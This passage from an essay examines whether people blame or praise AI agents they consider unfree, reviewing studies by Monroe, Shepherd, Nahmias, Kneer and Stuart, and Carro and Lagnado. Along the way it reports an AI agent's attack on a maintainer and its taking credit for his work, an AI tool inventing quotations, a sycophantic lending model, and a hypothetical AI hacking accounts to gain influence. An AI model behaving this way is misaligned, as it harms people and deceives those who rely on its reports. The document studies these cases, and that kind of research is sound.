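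But a second incident suggests that people escape blame mainly because they can't be identified, rather than because the machine is blamed instead. The technology site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article that included fake quotations from Shambaugh, made up by an AI tool. Ars Technica admitted this, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh says the site's readers understood whom to be unhappy with. They could blame people because they knew who had published the article. Shambaugh wants rules that make it possible to trace agents like Rathbun to their operators and hold the operators liable. Under such rules, people could call an agent spiteful and still hold its operator responsible.

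### Praise for artificial agents

Altehenger and Menges leave praise aside, but most of their reasoning also applies to it. Suppose Rathbun had accepted Shambaugh's refusal and helped a beginner write the code instead. Praise could encourage similar behaviour if someone used it to retrain the model or added it to the agent's files. It could also show others what the project values, and the maintainers might trust the agent with harder work. Protest has no exact counterpart in praise, although praise can likewise record that someone was treated well.

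Pereboom's aims of moral formation and good relations also give people reasons to praise an agent, whether or not it deserves the praise. His aim of protection gives them a reason to praise carefully, because someone who trusts an agent after one kind act may give it more access than is safe.

Praise can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog praised Rathbun's apology as taking responsibility. If developers rewarded agents for such apologies, the agents might learn to apologise without undoing the damage, much as the friendly lending model learned to agree with its customers.

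Gogoshin considers the objection that giving up on responsibility for AI would leave no room for praise. Gogoshin replies that praise can go wrong just as blame can, and that sharing credit among a group might work better than giving it to individuals. Undeserved praise does not hurt its target, but it can deprive someone else of credit. Rathbun boasted of its 36% speed-up, although Shambaugh had found the improvement, described how to make it and measured its effect before the agent wrote any code. He says this took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the type of computer to be worth including.

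## Experiments on whether people blame machines they think unfree

People who took sides over MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh did not have to say whether they thought the agent was free. Researchers have asked volunteers whether a machine is free, whether it is to blame, or both, usually after describing an imaginary machine that does something wrong. The answers bear on McKenna's view that the free will debate is about the actual practice of blaming and what could justify it. If people sincerely blame machines they think unfree, that practice may not depend on free will.

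### Choices and souls

Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle wanted to know whether people blame an agent because it can choose or because they think it has a soul. They asked each of 197 online volunteers to read about one of five agents: an ordinary human, a human whose thoughts could not control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot (Brown University, 2014). The agent broke seven rules, some more serious than others. The volunteers rated how much blame it deserved for each, then answered questions about its abilities and whether it had a soul.

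The volunteers blamed agents less when they thought them less free. They thought the ordinary human and the cyborg had free will, and blamed them most. They blamed the robot and the human without self-control least. Whether they thought an agent had a soul hardly mattered, since they generally thought the human without self-control had one and the cyborg did not. In a second experiment, 68% of 124 people said they believed in souls, but whether they thought an agent had one contributed only 7% to predicting whether they called it free, and nothing to predicting blame.

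The best predictors of both judgments were whether the agent could make intentional choices and whether it was free from the control of others. Together, these are close to free will in the choice sense, and the result suggests that people would blame a robot if they believed it made its own choices. However, the volunteers in the first experiment rated blame before abilities, so some may have decided that the robot was not to blame and then described its abilities to match.

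When people assign blame, they seem to care much more about the particular agent's ability to choose than about free will in general. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) argue that changing people's general belief in free will has little or no effect on their moral judgments. If so, someone could stop believing in free will and still blame a wrongdoer just as much.

### Machines with and without feelings

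Consciousness may matter too. In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, Shepherd (2014) told 179 people about Sal, a humanoid machine that behaves exactly like a person. Sal sees a man leave his wallet in a coffee shop and either steals it or returns it. Some participants read that Sal feels pain and consciously deliberates, while others read that Sal does neither.

On a six-point scale, agreement that Sal acted of his own free will averaged 4.98 for the conscious machine and 2.97 for the other. Consciousness accounted for about a third of the variation in answers once the study's other factors were set aside (partial eta squared = .34). Answers about moral responsibility and deserved blame followed the same pattern, as did answers about praise when Sal returned the wallet.

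In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall found a weaker connection. In their first study, 324 students read about either humans or robots that behaved just like humans. The students attributed less free will and less moral responsibility to the robots. It made no difference whether the robots had learned from experience or were fully programmed from the start, although philosophers often treat this difference as important.

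In their second study, 278 students read either that such robots were conscious or that they only appeared to be. The students rated the robots without consciousness as less free, but not as significantly less responsible. Of these robot experiments, this one comes closest to separating responsibility from freedom. But the effect on free will was small (the published statistics imply a partial eta squared of about .014) and barely reached statistical significance. The study could easily have failed to detect an equally small drop in responsibility.

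Their measure of responsibility also combined five statements, including some about blame, punishment for illegal acts and reward for good acts. A student who thought the robot deserved blame but not punishment could get the same score as one who thought the reverse.

The two experiments may have had different results because of their wording. Shepherd told people that the unconscious Sal does not consciously deliberate, which some may have taken to mean that Sal does not really make decisions. Nahmias and colleagues mentioned only pain, colours and emotions. They found that emotions explained the small effect on free will, whereas sensations such as hearing music did not. They suggest that people think an agent is free only if things can matter to it.

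### What the machine knew

An agent may also escape blame because it did not know what it was doing. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) describes a robot called Jarvis that manages potato fields. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser despite a 20% chance that it will pollute the groundwater, which could harm people nearby. The simplest version of Jarvis has no concept of pollution or human health. A more advanced version has both concepts and can work out what people are thinking, and the most advanced also has something like emotions.

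The 347 participants blamed the simplest Jarvis much less than the other two (partial eta squared .131) and were much less willing to say it knew about the risk (.347). Adding the emotion-like states made no difference. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) similarly found that people judge machines more like humans when they think the machines have more agency, but not when they think the machines have more experience.

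Participants thought that using the fertiliser was about equally wrong whichever Jarvis did it, so they could think a machine had done something wrong without blaming it much. Kneer and Stuart asked how much blame Jarvis "deserves", which sounds more like moral criticism than causal fault, but we can't infer from the answers whether anyone thought Jarvis should suffer. Kneer and Stuart also did not ask about freedom, so blame may have fallen because the simplest Jarvis seemed ignorant rather than unfree.

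People apparently mean such judgments literally. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave participants the option of saying that a robot "knew" something only in scare quotes, and most declined.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that people shift blame from a company to its machine as the machine becomes more sophisticated. Their evidence for this is weaker, because the difference in how much participants blamed the company that owned Jarvis fell just short of statistical significance.

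### Recent studies of agents and chatbots

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. In one version, the user orders the hacking. In another, the user only asks the AI to make money, and the AI chooses the method. In a third, the AI also chooses the goal, because it has worked out that money would increase its influence.

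On a scale from 0 to 100, participants blamed the system less when it followed orders (an average of 47) than when it chose the method (74) or both the method and the goal (73). They rated the obedient system's causal responsibility separately, at 62, so they evidently distinguished blame from causing harm. Carro and Lagnado varied the system's autonomy but did not ask participants about punishment or whether they thought the system had free will.

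When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles and had an AI order a human to hack the accounts, blame for the obedient human averaged about 87, presumably because participants thought the human could have refused. This suggests that the obvious guilt of the user who gave the order was not the only reason the obedient system received less blame.

This supports Monroe's finding that freedom from other people's control matters. It also agrees with an older study of workplace accidents. NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* reports that the study's 164 participants blamed robots only if they believed the robots were autonomous. According to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, the participants blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as the human involved.

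Carro and Lagnado's results complicate the idea that people blame a machine's makers less because they blame the machine. When the story included a careless developer, participants blamed the user less but blamed the AI about as much as before. They also judged the developer much the same whether the AI followed orders or chose its own method.

Surveys about existing systems are less consistent with Shepherd's result. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) found that people rate the agency of AI systems, such as their ability to plan and act, above that of inanimate objects but below that of ants. They rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock. Yet they generally gave AI systems higher ratings for moral agency, and considered a self-driving Tesla as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. People may therefore attribute some responsibility to machines that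 they think feel almost nothing. There was also a hint of this in the second robot study by Nahmias and colleagues. But agency is not the same as free will, and being as responsible as a chimpanzee implies only limited responsibility.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people how much control over, and responsibility for, their actions chatbots have. The most common explanation for the ratings, at 39%, was that chatbots are only programmed code. Another 31% pointed to the humans behind them. Because the question combined control and responsibility, the ratings don't show whether anyone would attribute one without the other.

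Blame can also be mixed up with the question of who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility and cites earlier work in which people expected developers to pay more than users for harm caused by machines.

### Two readings of blame without freedom

In most of these experiments, people blamed machines less when the machines seemed less free or less independent. The obedient hacking system still received an average blame rating of 47 out of 100, but nobody knows whether the participants who blamed it thought it was unfree. They may have believed it could have refused.

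The evidence about humans is clearer. In another of Shepherd's experiments, Jim punches a man with a hand he cannot consciously control. When the story described Jim as a violent man who enjoyed fighting, people tended to deny that he acted of his own free will (2.91 on a six-point scale) but to agree that he deserved blame (4.23). When it described him as peaceful, the average blame rating was only 3.20.

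Figdor and Phelan (2015), in *Is Free Will Necessary For Moral Responsibility?*, asked 128 participants to suppose that brain chemistry completely causes every human decision. Some participants answered a question about free will, and the rest answered one about responsibility. Of those asked about responsibility, 84% said that people should be held morally responsible in that case, while only 60% of those asked about free will said that people could make decisions of their own free will.

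One reading is that ordinary blame does not presuppose free will. People may blame Jim because the punch fits his violent character, much as Altehenger and colleagues think a taxi can be ruthless whether or not it could have been otherwise. This would be a problem for McKenna, but he could reply that people can blame someone without noticing what would justify the blame. Someone may resent Jim without thinking about freedom, though the resentment may be fair only if Jim could have held back.

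On the other reading, people think blame requires freedom but sometimes misapply that standard. Shepherd suspects that Jim's violent character made people want to blame him and biased their answers. The way a machine behaves could mislead people similarly. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a review of research on the public desire to punish AI, cites the view that whether a machine appears to have free will matters more in social interaction than whether it does. Someone might say in a questionnaire that a chatbot isn't free and still get angry when it insults her.

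When Figdor and Phelan asked in follow-up studies whether people *are* responsible, instead of whether they *should be held* responsible, the shares affirming responsibility and free will were almost the same, at 65% and 61%. Some of the earlier participants may have meant only that holding people responsible is a good policy, which is the kind of useful pretence that McKenna excludes. But a gap returned, at 73% to 63%, when the example was cheating at poker instead of eating a banana. The gap also depended on the order of the questions, since people who answered the one about responsibility first gave similar answers to both.

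### A design that could decide between them

A better experiment would vary only the machine's freedom. All participants could read that a lender orders its language model to recommend a loan, and that the model complies although it knows the loan will ruin the customer. Half would also read that the model can refuse harmful orders, and the other half that it cannot. The model's knowledge has to be the same in both versions, because Kneer and Stuart's results suggest that knowledge affects blame.

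The participants would rate the model's freedom and then answer separate questions about whether it caused the loss, whether the advice shows something bad about it, and whether it deserves to be worse off even if that would do no good. Half of them should answer these questions in the opposite order. The researchers would also need to decide beforehand how small a difference in blame would count as none, and recruit enough people to detect any larger difference.

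This would show whether people blame a machine they think unfree, but not whether they are making a mistake by their own standards. To test that, the researchers could go back to the people who called the machine both unfree and blameworthy, point out the two answers, and ask whether they wanted to change either. Because people may change an answer just because someone questions it, a comparison group should be questioned in the same way about two answers that do not conflict.

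The second reading would be favoured if many more people withdrew their blame than in the comparison group, because they would be treating the model's lack of freedom as an excuse they had overlooked. It would also be favoured if people kept the blame but decided that the model must have been free after all. If they kept both answers, and did the same for a human employee who could not refuse, it would be much harder to argue that ordinary blame presupposes free will.
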